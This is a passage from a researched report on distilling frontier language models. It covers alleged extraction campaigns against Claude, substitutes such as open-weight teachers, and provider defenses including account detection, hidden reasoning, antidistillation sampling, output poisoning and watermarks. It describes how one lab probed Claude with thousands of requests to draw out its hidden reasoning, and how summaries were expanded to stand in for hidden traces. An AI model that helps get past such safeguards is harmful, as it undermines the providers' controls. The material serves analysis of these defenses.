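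Bits measure how unpredictable a text is, not how useful it is. A page of random letters carries more bits than a proof of the same length. Many of a trace's bits only record which of several equivalent phrasings the teacher used. Training on NuminaMath's 100,000 solutions lowered the student's score by ten points, even though they contain far more information than LIMO's 817.

A one-bit verdict can also have more effect than its size suggests, because it applies to a whole answer the student wrote and can change the probability of thousands of tokens at once. The student supplies the text, and the judge only has to indicate whether to make it more or less likely. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' 4,358 bits were valuable for a similar reason, because they pointed to abilities the model already had.

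For leverage, the relevant quantity is what a frontier output adds to what the lab could have gotten elsewhere. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with a panel of frontier models on about 92% of yes-or-no rubric verdicts on medical answers. Given the open-weight model's verdict, the panel's verdict adds at most

$$-0.92\log_2 0.92 - 0.08\log_2 0.08 \approx 0.4 \text{ bits}$$

Some of that 0.4 will come from the frontier models' mistakes. On questions where the open-weight judge does no better than guessing, a frontier verdict would still provide one full bit of information.

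### The reported campaigns in tokens

In his Interconnects post, Lambert estimated that the roughly 16.4 million alleged Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The two campaigns would then have collected 7.5 to 20 times as much as Olmo 3's SFT dataset, which has 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and that making a dataset like Olmo 3's ten times larger would be reasonable. At Claude Fable 5.2's current output price, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million to $16 million.

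This estimate depends most on the assumed length of each exchange, which looks high for agent work. Pan and colleagues' successful coding runs averaged about 1,000 new tokens per turn. If each exchange was one such turn, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's set, and some of those would be tool output that Claude did not write. An exchange can easily reach 10,000 tokens if it includes the history that the model processes again at every turn, but that history adds no new training text. Long written solutions would fit Lambert's figure better. Anthropic doesn't report how many exchanges were of each kind.

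On Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. The s1 and LIMO sets each contain less than a hundredth as many outputs, but they helped student models that did not yet reason at length. DeepSeek had released R1, which already did, a year before Anthropic's accusation, so it had little to gain from a few thousand more examples of long reasoning. Examples of skills its models still lacked could have been more valuable.

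### Quantities by use

The ranges below run from small successful experiments to large public datasets or typical runs, whether or not a frontier model wrote the original outputs. For chat answers, the upper end is Tülu 3's million prompts, which Lambert puts at about 500 million tokens. The costs use Claude Fable 5.2's prices, except for agent runs and scoring programs. They assume 500 output tokens per comparison, 1,000 per live grading and 5,000 per practice task, and leave out the short prompts used to generate answers and tasks. Costs for agent runs use SWE-smith's upper limit of $5.50 per successful run. The figures exclude outputs that a lab buys but discards during selection, which can outnumber the ones it keeps.

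| Use | Typical number of outputs | Tokens the frontier model writes | Cost | Reusable without further access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers for SFT | 1,000 to 1 million | 750,000 to 500 million | $30 to $20,000 | Yes |
| Reasoning solutions for SFT | 1,000 to 1.2 million | 8 million to 10 billion, much of it hidden | $330 to $400,000 | Yes |
| Agent runs for SFT | 78 to 60,000 | Up to about 3 billion, including tool output | $430 to $330,000 | Yes |
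| Preference labels | 10,000 to 354,000 | 5 million to 177 million | $360 to $12,700 | Yes, and so is a reward model trained on them |
| Scoring programs | 80 | Tens of thousands | Under $10 | Yes |
| Practice tasks with tests | 1,400 to 50,000 | 7 million to 250 million | $280 to $10,000 | Yes, until the student always solves them |
| Live grading in RL | About 1 million | 1 billion | $82,000 for short answers, $860,000 for agent runs | No, except as training data for another judge |
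| Choosing between versions | 4,000 to 20,000 | 2 million to 10 million | $144 to $720 | No, each new version needs new verdicts |

A lab can train on its stored o1 answers indefinitely, but it would have to go back to a provider for demonstrations of anything newer models have since learned to do. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained on o1's answers warned, according to AsiaOne, that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced providers.

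## What replaces frontier outputs when access is cut

A lab that loses access to a frontier model keeps the outputs it has stored and loses only future ones. The damage depends on what it can use instead. Researchers have tested substitutes for most uses of frontier outputs and often measured only a small loss, although few of these tests used student models near the frontier.

### Reasoning without a teacher

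In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero alongside R1. It trained R1-Zero with RL alone, starting from the V3 base model and rewarding correct answers to problems that a program could check. No model supplied worked reasoning. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. R1, which also learned from long worked examples, reached 79.8%. DeepSeek added those examples partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

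A teacher made more difference to a smaller model. DeepSeek also ran RL for more than 10,000 steps on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which then scored 47.0% on the same contest. SFT on R1's outputs took the same base model to 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The model therefore scored about 25 points lower without a teacher, at least with that amount of RL. But anyone can download R1, so losing access to closed models would not have caused that drop.

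It is hard to be sure that a model was trained without other models' outputs. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 models trained by RL directly from the base model, because most such experiments start from models whose training data is secret. But their base model's midtraining data included reasoning traces, some of them generated by OpenAI's models. Microsoft has presented a recent model as having learned to reason without other models' traces, but the web now contains so many that removing them all would be difficult. R1-Zero is a cleaner case because its base model predates most of these traces, even if its training data included some ChatGPT text.

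Even when a student model almost never succeeds, a lab can start training it without a teacher by running several rounds of rejection sampling on the student's own attempts. This is slow and takes GPU time, but the lab doesn't need anyone's permission.

### Open-weight teachers

Most labs would not have to go that far. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.3 million SFT examples. Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B wrote most of the mathematics, programming and science solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 answered the chat and safety prompts. During RL, Qwen3 32B graded the open-ended answers on the institute's own machines, with its reasoning switched off to save time. After a longer RL run, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 78.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 70.9 for Qwen3 32B. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 57.5, compared with 67.3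 for Qwen3 32B.

The team still paid for closed models for a few jobs. GPT-4.1 wrote tests for filtering the programming solutions. For the version of Olmo 3 without long reasoning traces, agents built on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 produced about 29,000 recordings of themselves searching scientific papers and the web. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also wrote 200,000 tool-use conversations, simulating the user and the tools as well as the assistant. The team did not test an open-weight model for these jobs, so its choice does not show that a closed one was necessary.

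Thinking Machines, an American company, used open-weight teachers for a much larger model. Its Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token. After pretraining on 45 trillion tokens, the company did a first round of SFT on data generated by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It describes this round as a small fraction of the compute, with most going to RL on more than 30 million attempts. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) dates the release to July 15. These are some of the scores that Thinking Machines published:

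| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 97.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.7% | 29.4% | 53.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 46.0% | 50.2% | 64.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.6% | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.3% | 50.7% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 51.3% | 84.6% |

Inkling roughly matched Kimi K2.5, the only teacher its developer named, and clearly beat it at command-line work. Both models remained far behind Claude Fable 5. Inkling's developer and Anthropic also differ in compute, experience and much else, so measuring how much of Inkling's gap came from the choice of teacher would require training a second Inkling on Claude's outputs.

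No provider can withdraw a model that a lab has already downloaded. Some downloadable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma, come from the same companies whose frontier models a rival might lose access to. A lab may lose little by switching to one of them, since the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

### Preference pairs from two weak models

Tülu 3's preference data relied on GPT-4o to score answers written by strong models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed both the GPT-4o judge and the strong models. They had two Qwen models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion, answer the same 271,000 prompts, and always marked the larger model's answer as better without checking whether it was.

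Geng and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on these pairs with DPO. Its average over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when it was trained on the original GPT-4o-judged data. The preferred answers came from a model that averaged 57.5. They estimated that GPT-4o's scoring cost about $10,000. When they had GPT-4o relabel the weak pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and the model trained on those labels scored 62.9.

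A toy experiment shows how a student model can improve by learning from answers worse than its own. A small Llama model put an average of 5.9 bold headings in an answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. DPO instead taught the model the direction of the preference, and its average moved well past both examples. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. After DPO on pairs that preferred two headings to three, it used 1.1.

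Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Let $\theta^*$ be the ideal parameters, *c* those of the stronger teacher and *r* those of the weaker one, all scaled to length 1. Training the student to prefer *c*'s labels over *r*'s moves it, on average, along *c* − *r*, and

$$(c-r)\cdot\theta^* = \alpha_c-\alpha_r$$

where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely each teacher points in the ideal direction, with 1 for a perfect match. If they are 0.3 and 0.1, the result is +0.2, so the step has a useful component even for a student that is already at 0.8. Imitating *c* would drag that student towards 0.3. The step also carries over some of the teachers' mistakes. With many parameters, these rarely line up with the student's own mistakes, but they build up if training goes on too long.

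The two models have to differ enough in quality. The student's gains grew with the difference up to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32-billion or 14-billion one made it worse, possibly because DPO made the student less likely to produce either answer, and both were better than what it wrote itself.

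The method replaced frontier outputs at only one stage of training, because the student had already been through SFT on answers from stronger models, including GPT-4o. The same idea also worked on reasoning in Ettinger and colleagues' Olmo 3, and the advantage lasted through RL. Their 7-billion-parameter student averaged 74.1 when it trained on pairs of this kind between SFT and RL, and 71.9 without them, in one run of each.

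### Rubrics without a judge

Open-weight judges are the obvious replacement for a frontier grader, and GPT-OSS-120B already agrees with human experts about as well as the frontier models do. A lab can also replace the judge with small scoring programs, or use no judge at all. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a model answers much better when it can read the rubric first. On medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met 33% of the weighted criteria without the rubric and 78% with it in the prompt.

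Their method trains the model to answer as if it had seen the rubric. The student writes an answer *y* to the prompt *x* alone. A frozen copy of the original model reads the prompt, the rubric *R* and the student's answer, and computes its own probabilities for every next token along the way. The loss is the average mismatch between the two:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\; p_0(\cdot\mid x,R,y_{<t})\big), \qquad y\sim p$$

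Here $p_0$ is the frozen copy, *T* is the length of the answer, and *D* is a capped version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. In the warfarin example, the rubric rewards a warning about bleeding. After "avoid ibuprofen because it can", the copy given the rubric would give "cause bleeding" a higher probability, and the student would learn to do the same without the rubric.

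Rezaei and colleagues compared self-distillation with ordinary RL on four Qwen models, using GPT-4o mini as the RL judge. Self-distillation produced an average gain of 6.1 points in medicine, against 5.9 for RL, and 4.9 in science, against 4.5, which they treat as a tie. RL needed about 1.0 million judge calls for each medical run and 1.6 million for each science run, while self-distillation needed none. Self-distillation also needed only one attempt per prompt, where RL used 16. In an audit by a language model, the share of false medical claims rose from 30.5% to 45.1% with RL and to 35.1% with self-distillation.

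GPT-4o mini is a weak judge, however. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, RL tied with the method in medicine (36.7 against 36.8) and beat it in science (39.2 against 35.9). The student also captured only about 20% of the benefit of reading the rubric in medicine and 11% in science. The method replaces a million gradings, but the lab still needs experts or a model to write a rubric for each prompt, which means thousands of rubrics.

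### Specialist teachers trained in-house

A lab can also make its own teachers. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, it copies its model several times, trains each copy by RL in one field, and then combines the specialists' skills in a single student. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe how the phone maker Xiaomi used this for its MiMo-V2-Flash model. The student attempts a problem, and the specialist for that field reads the attempt and reports how likely it would have been to write each token. The student's update gives each token the weight

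$$A_t = \log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where *q* is the specialist and *p* the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the specialist gives it 40%, the weight is +0.69, and the token becomes more likely. If the specialist gives it 2%, the weight is −2.3. Ordinary RL has just one score for the whole attempt, so it needs far more attempts to find out which tokens mattered. On programming tasks, Ma and colleagues' student reached its specialist's level after about 30,000 attempts, while RL on all fields together needed at least 150,000 to come close.

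| Model and test | After SFT | Specialist | Combined student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 45.4 | 54.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, IFBench (following instructions) | 42.7 | 78.4 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, SWE-bench Verified | 35.8 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, IFBench | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |

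A customer could not use Claude or GPT-6 Astra as the specialist, because the method needs the teacher's token probabilities. Open-weight models provide these, but an outside teacher may not suit the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with the much stronger Qwen3-235B, the student scored 45.6 on AIME 2025, no better than before. With another version of the loss, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.9. At the start of training, the outside model's probabilities differed from the student's about five times as much as the specialist's did, so the outside model assigned low probability to much of what the student wrote.

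*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Xiaomi and NVIDIA among the developers that now use this method. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA uses an earlier version of the student as a teacher for skills that none of its specialists cover.

SFT on a larger teacher's text can still transfer more of a particular skill than on-policy distillation. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student recovered 99.3% of its 8-billion-parameter teachers' performance on agent tasks through SFT, and 73.3% through on-policy distillation. But SFT lowered its scores on unrelated tests by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation. A lab that buys text from a closed model has to accept more of this forgetting or repair it later.

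These specialists also relied on other models' outputs. Before running their own RL, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model partly on answers from GPT-OSS-120B and on coding runs by other open-weight models.

### Human experts

For skills that no open-weight model has, a lab can pay people to write solutions. American developers already spend heavily on this through companies such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, which hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to solve problems and write down their reasoning. If a hard problem takes an expert two hours at $100 an hour, 10,000 solutions cost $2 million. Generating the same number with Claude Fable 5.2, including the reasoning, costs about $3,300.

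Paying experts to write solutions is probably the worst way to spend that money. If an expert instead writes a problem with a reliable check, the student model can attempt it thousands of times. Thinking Machines used both human-made and synthetic environments for Inkling's RL. The HealthBench experiments with rubrics showed that experts are not always better than models at supporting tasks.

China has no comparable industry selling expert-written data. Building one would require money and organization more than rare technology, and the country has plenty of experts to hire. The large technology companies could also use data from their own shops, videos and devices. Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have less data of their own, so losing access to frontier outputs would probably hurt them more.

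### Temporary setback or lasting dependence

Critics of the US position expect a cut-off to slow rivals only briefly. Like Lambert, they think that frontier outputs mainly help a model begin to solve a problem, and that RL then produces most of the gains. Open-weight models, people or successful attempts by the lab's own model can provide that initial help instead. The hard parts of RL are building varied environments, writing checks that the model cannot cheat and keeping thousands of GPUs busy, and a lab cannot get these through an API. Ettinger and colleagues' results give this some support. Extending Olmo 3's RL from 750 to 2,300 steps raised the 32-billion-parameter model's IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1. The version without long reasoning traces scored 8.2 on AIME 2025 after SFT, 23.3 after preference training and 57.9 after RL.

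Their smaller reasoning model fits the account less well. It scored 57.6 on AIME 2025 after SFT, and preference training and RL together added only seven points. Like OpenThinker3, it got most of its skill from imitating teacher models.

Anthropic and US officials say that rivals depend on extraction, and the best argument for this is the gap in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined. Copying an expensive model lets a lab skip much of the trial and error behind it. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that this shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Without copying, a rival would have to make up the missing progress each time the frontier moved, using chips that US export controls make hard to get. If Anthropic's account of the extraction campaigns is right, the effort the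 labs put into them also suggests they value the outputs.

But the evidence behind Epoch AI's estimate comes largely from open-weight teachers. Its main example is Qwen models distilled from R1, and another is Olmo 3, which did well with about a sixth of the training tokens of comparable models. A lab cut off from Claude could still make those savings, so only part of distillation's value depends on access to a closed model.

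The best reply on Anthropic's side is that the open-weight teachers may have gained some of their skill from closed models. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's outputs, for example, Inkling may have inherited some of Claude's skill through Kimi. A cut-off wouldn't remove those skills, since the weights are already public. But it would stop open-weight models from gaining new ones this way, so they might improve more slowly.

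The experiment that would test Lambert's physics example would have a frontier model teach one student and an open-weight model teach another, then give both students equal amounts of RL. It could also help decide between these views if researchers pretrained the base model on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and added a third student, whose teacher had learned by RL with no other model's outputs anywhere in its training history. The critics would be right if the student with the frontier teacher lost its lead during RL, while Anthropic's case would be much stronger if that student kept it. The difference between the other two students would show how much the open-weight teacher had inherited from other models.

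The size of a lasting lead would also translate into compute. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling's reasoning scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of RL. If every tenfold increase in attempts adds *b* points, a lead of Δ points is worth a factor of

$$10^{\Delta/b}$$

in attempts. With *b* at 10, a three-point lead is worth a factor of two, so a lab without frontier outputs would need 60 million attempts to match a rival's 30 million. A lab with spare GPUs could make that up in weeks or months, but one that is already short of chips might not catch up before the next frontier model came out.

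## What providers can detect and blunt

A frontier provider can cut off a rival only if it knows which accounts the rival is using. Otherwise, it has to make its outputs less useful for training without making them worse for honest customers.

### Identity checks and regional limits

Anthropic does not sell Claude to companies in China or to their subsidiaries abroad. This restriction applies whatever the customer asks for, so in principle it stops a rival among these companies from buying one-letter verdicts as well as long solutions.

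The hard part is identifying the customer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company may require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of unauthorized resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. In February, Anthropic also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most.

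Banning accounts has had limited effect because the resellers that supply rivals replace closed accounts. Anthropic says it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organization so it can act against all of that organization's accounts together.

A rival may not need an account. Anthropic reported in September that some resellers save and sell their customers' exchanges with Claude, and that the Chinese company SenseTime used transcripts bought from such vendors. Regional limits don't stop a competitor in a supported country, such as xAI, from opening an account in its own name. In that case, the main restriction is the contract it agrees to.

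### Coordinated accounts and repetitive prompts

Providers can rarely identify distillation from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Many businesses might send a similar prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

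Detection therefore depends on linking accounts to each other. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic has built classifiers to find such groups and to recognize prompts designed to draw out step-by-step reasoning. In their September advisory, the US agencies also suggested looking for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately and for unusual ratios of usage to subscriptions. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* adds throughput on the scale of a large company.

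Spreading the work over many accounts weakens these signals. At the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, equivalent to 17 coding tasks of 50 calls each. A programmer running several agents could plausibly need that many.

When a rival forwards its own users' requests, their content doesn't help the provider detect the forwarding, because the prompts are ordinary work. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot used 5,380 accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as its Kimi model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Each account sent fewer than six requests a day on average.

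*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) distinguishes defenses that act on one response from those that look across a batch of related queries. The paper infers from public reports that batch-level detection probably works only in hindsight. Anthropic says it does block requests once it is confident that they belong to a campaign. But it also counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, which suggests that a campaign can collect a great deal before it is blocked.

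A single provider may also see only part of a rival's pipeline. Anthropic says Zhipu (Z.AI) collected solutions to security problems from another US lab's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. The agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to share information about such campaigns. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other labs, but SecureWorld points out that competing labs have no established way to cooperate on the scale the agencies propose.

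### Hidden and summarized reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold raw reasoning traces, which makes their models less useful as teachers for SFT. Anthropic also uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to paraphrase and shorten the text between an agent's tool calls when it runs from 50 to 500 tokens, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report. The original text often explains what the agent is doing and why, so it can teach a student model much of what a reasoning trace would.

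Anthropic tested its defenses by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. The defenses clearly reduced these models' gains in agentic coding and cyberattack tests, but the biology results were mixed. The company called the defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

Some labs have obtained the hidden reasoning traces. Anthropic describes one that sent over 12,000 test requests to find ways of making Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Starting with Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before Claude's reasoning, a common step in such attempts.

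A rival may not need the original trace, though. Javaheri and colleagues had a small model expand the summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini into approximate reasoning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the result, then applied RL. The student did about as well in mathematics as one trained on the full hidden traces. Earlier researchers had found that summaries made poor training material, but they tested the student immediately after SFT, before RL could improve it.

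The researchers tested only small student models, and only on mathematics, so summaries may protect a frontier model's harder skills better. A provider could also remove more information, but that would withhold steps that a mathematician asking for a proof needs.

### Altered responses for suspected distillers

The September advisory recommends giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. SecureWorld lists three methods: reducing the depth of reasoning, taking a different but correct path to the answer, and varying the style. The agencies advise secrecy because a distiller who knew about the change could work around it.

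Less reasoning could make almost any output worse, including a grade. The other two methods affect only a student model that imitates the text. If a rival asks which of two answers is better, the reply may be a single letter, which has no path or style to change.

Providers already use some related measures. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak of Claude Code's source code, which showed that Anthropic's API could add fake tool definitions to a session's hidden instructions, presumably to spoil recordings of the session as training data.

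*DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine configurations that altered, poisoned or restricted outputs and found that most gave limited protection against even the simplest attacker.

Blocking a whole subject can be more effective. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up using Fable for cybersecurity because of the model's safeguards. Such a block can stop a model from grading answers and writing tests as well as from providing solutions. But Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6 and another US lab's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker, so the block did more to protect Fable than to deprive Zhipu of help.

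### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed choosing the teacher's tokens so that its text still answers the question but harms a student trained on it. The provider doesn't know what student a rival will use, so it uses a small proxy model with parameters θ. Let ℓ(θ) be the proxy's loss on tasks the provider wants to protect, such as mathematics problems. For each possible next token *a*, the provider wants to know how much the loss would rise if the proxy took one small training step on that token:

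$$\Delta(a) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a\mid x,y_{<t})\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

Here η is the size of the step. Computing this for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so Savani and colleagues use an approximation. They compute the gradient $g=\nabla\ell(\theta)$ once and make a second copy of the proxy with parameters θ + ε*g*, which is slightly worse at mathematics. Then they compare the two copies:

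$$\hat\Delta(a) = \frac{\log p_{\theta+\varepsilon g}(a\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(a\mid x,y_{<t})}{\varepsilon}$$

If the worse copy considers a token more likely than the original does, training on that token tends to make a model worse at mathematics too. The teacher then samples its next token from

$$\tilde q(a) \propto q(a\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda\hat\Delta(a)}$$

where *q* is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defense.

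Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives "So" a probability of 60%, "Now" 39.99% and the irrelevant word "fiber" 0.01%. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 0 for "So", 0.4 for "Now" and 1 for "fiber", then "So" and "Now" each end up at about 50% and "fiber" at 0.02%. The text still reads normally. If λ is ten times larger, "fiber" appears 9% of the time.

This matches what happened to real outputs. When the teacher still got 82% of grade-school mathematics problems right, a sample solution was readable, except that it called the customer in the problem "Stingy Betty". At 71% accuracy, another sample began by repeating "fiber" several times and claiming to handle only technical web requests, then solved the problem correctly. At 28%, the sample was mostly gibberish in several languages.

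Antidistillation sampling harmed students more than simply making the teacher more random. It pushed the student below its undistilled score while the teacher's accuracy was still 70%, whereas ordinary high-temperature sampling had to reduce the teacher's accuracy to 20% to do the same. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so the provider did not need to know the student's model family.

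Savani and colleagues assumed that a rival would train on every trace equally. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested a student that gives more weight to the traces likely to help it most. They also proposed a cheaper defense called Product-of-Experts, which samples from a blend of the teacher *q* and the proxy *p*:

$$\tilde q(a) \propto q(a\mid x,y_{<t})^{1-\gamma}\,p_\theta(a\mid x,y_{<t})^{\gamma}$$

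The blend suppresses tokens that the teacher considers much more likely than the proxy does. These are the results on grade-school mathematics, with γ at 0.65:

| Defense | Teacher's accuracy | Student trained on all traces equally | Student that reweights the traces | Time to generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
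| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Reweighting reduced the effect of antidistillation sampling from 23 points to 5, about as much as the teacher itself lost. The proxy here was nearly half the size of the teacher, so the extra time would matter less for a frontier model with a relatively smaller proxy. Product-of-Experts kept the reasoning more readable, but honest customers would probably lose most on hard questions, where a frontier model has knowledge that a small proxy lacks.

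Other simple countermeasures weaken the defense. Libon and colleagues found that removing repetitive passages from the traces considerably improved the student. Javaheri and colleagues tested levels of poisoning that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30%. After RL, students trained on these traces almost matched one trained on clean traces, and did better than with RL alone. The harm lasted only when poisoning cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, which would make the teacher commercially useless.

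Two recent papers try to improve the trade-off. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) aims to keep the teacher's reasoning fluent while making it less useful for training. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style of traces, and the effect persisted after an automatic paraphraser reworded and reordered sentences. That is a mild test, since the paraphraser dates from 2023 and a rival could use a much stronger model.

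Libon and colleagues warn that a defense tested only against weak attackers can be worse than no defense if companies or regulators rely on it. They want researchers to state how many queries and distinct prompts an attacker has and what the API allows.

### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can also mark its text to test later whether a rival trained on it. Before each new token, a common scheme uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, one called green. The model then chooses green tokens slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

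A student trained on enough of this text learns a faint preference for the same green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this radioactivity. To test for it, the provider has the student write *N* tokens and counts the green ones, *G*. A model that never saw the watermark should choose green about half the time, so the provider computes

$$z = \frac{G-N/2}{\sqrt{N}/2}$$

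If 5,220 of 10,000 tokens are green, *z* is 4.4, and chance would produce a count that high less than once in 100,000 tests. The same share of 1,000 tokens would be weak evidence, since chance would produce a share that high about 9% of the time. *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024) gives one in 100,000 as an example of a high-confidence threshold.

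*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the test passed this threshold even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. The signal's strength also depended on how robust the watermark was and how the researchers fine-tuned the student model. Without a watermark, detection was difficult in the most realistic cases.

The test can provide evidence after a rival releases a model, but it doesn't prevent the training. Rewording the text can weaken the signal, as Javaheri and colleagues note of watermarks generally. A positive result doesn't prove that the rival bought the text, which may have come from a web crawl or a public dataset. The test works only if the student learned from the provider's wording, so it misses a lab that buys only scores or tests.

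### Verdicts, tests and evaluation

The table compares the uses, with typical volumes taken from the earlier estimates. The last column covers the case where an honest customer sends the same kind of request and gets an altered answer.

| Use | Typical volume | Pattern a provider might see | Ordinary work that looks similar | Harm to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning solutions for SFT | 1,000 to 1.2 million | Many unrelated hard problems, with requests for full reasoning | Tutoring, benchmark tests | Small if only the reasoning is shorter |
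| Agent runs for SFT | 78 to 60,000 runs, often with dozens of calls each | Many projects, or repeated runs of one task | Software development | Small for shorter explanations, large for worse actions |
| Preference labels | 10,000 to 354,000 | One template with changing pairs of answers | Product testing, quality control | Large, since the verdict is the product |
| Live grading | About 1 million | Bursts of one template, with several answers to each problem | Large-scale quality control | Large |
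| Tasks and tests | 1,400 to 50,000 | Varied code and requests for tests | Software testing | Large, since a weak test can let a bug through |
| Scoring programs | 80 | Almost none | Any programming work | Large if the program is wrong |
| Choosing between versions | 4,000 to 20,000 | One template, used again for each new version | Product testing, independent evaluation | Large |

Live grading is the easiest of these uses to spot, but a lab can avoid the need for it by buying fewer verdicts and training its own judge. Anthropic's September report shows that a provider can sometimes identify the less visible uses. It says Zhipu had Claude judge outputs, filter training data and write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Xiaomi had Claude judge answers. Both labs were also collecting training text through many accounts, so these cases don't show that Anthropic could have recognized the grading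 or test writing if the labs had done nothing else.

It is also hard for a provider to make verdicts less useful to rivals without making them worse for honest customers. A provider can shorten the reasoning in a long solution and leave the answer correct, but it can only degrade a verdict by making the answer less reliable. If it reverses one verdict in ten at random, the measured difference between two versions of the rival's model shrinks by a fifth. The rival can make up for this by buying about 56% more verdicts, which adds about $80 to the earlier estimate of $144 for a round of comparisons. An honest company that uses the verdicts to check individual answers still gets one in ten deliberately reversed.

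A consistent bias, such as favoring longer answers, would hurt a rival more, but it would mislead an honest customer in the same way.

Sabotaged tests are unlikely to do much damage to a lab that checks its tests before training, but a programmer in a hurry may check them less carefully.

### The cost to honest customers

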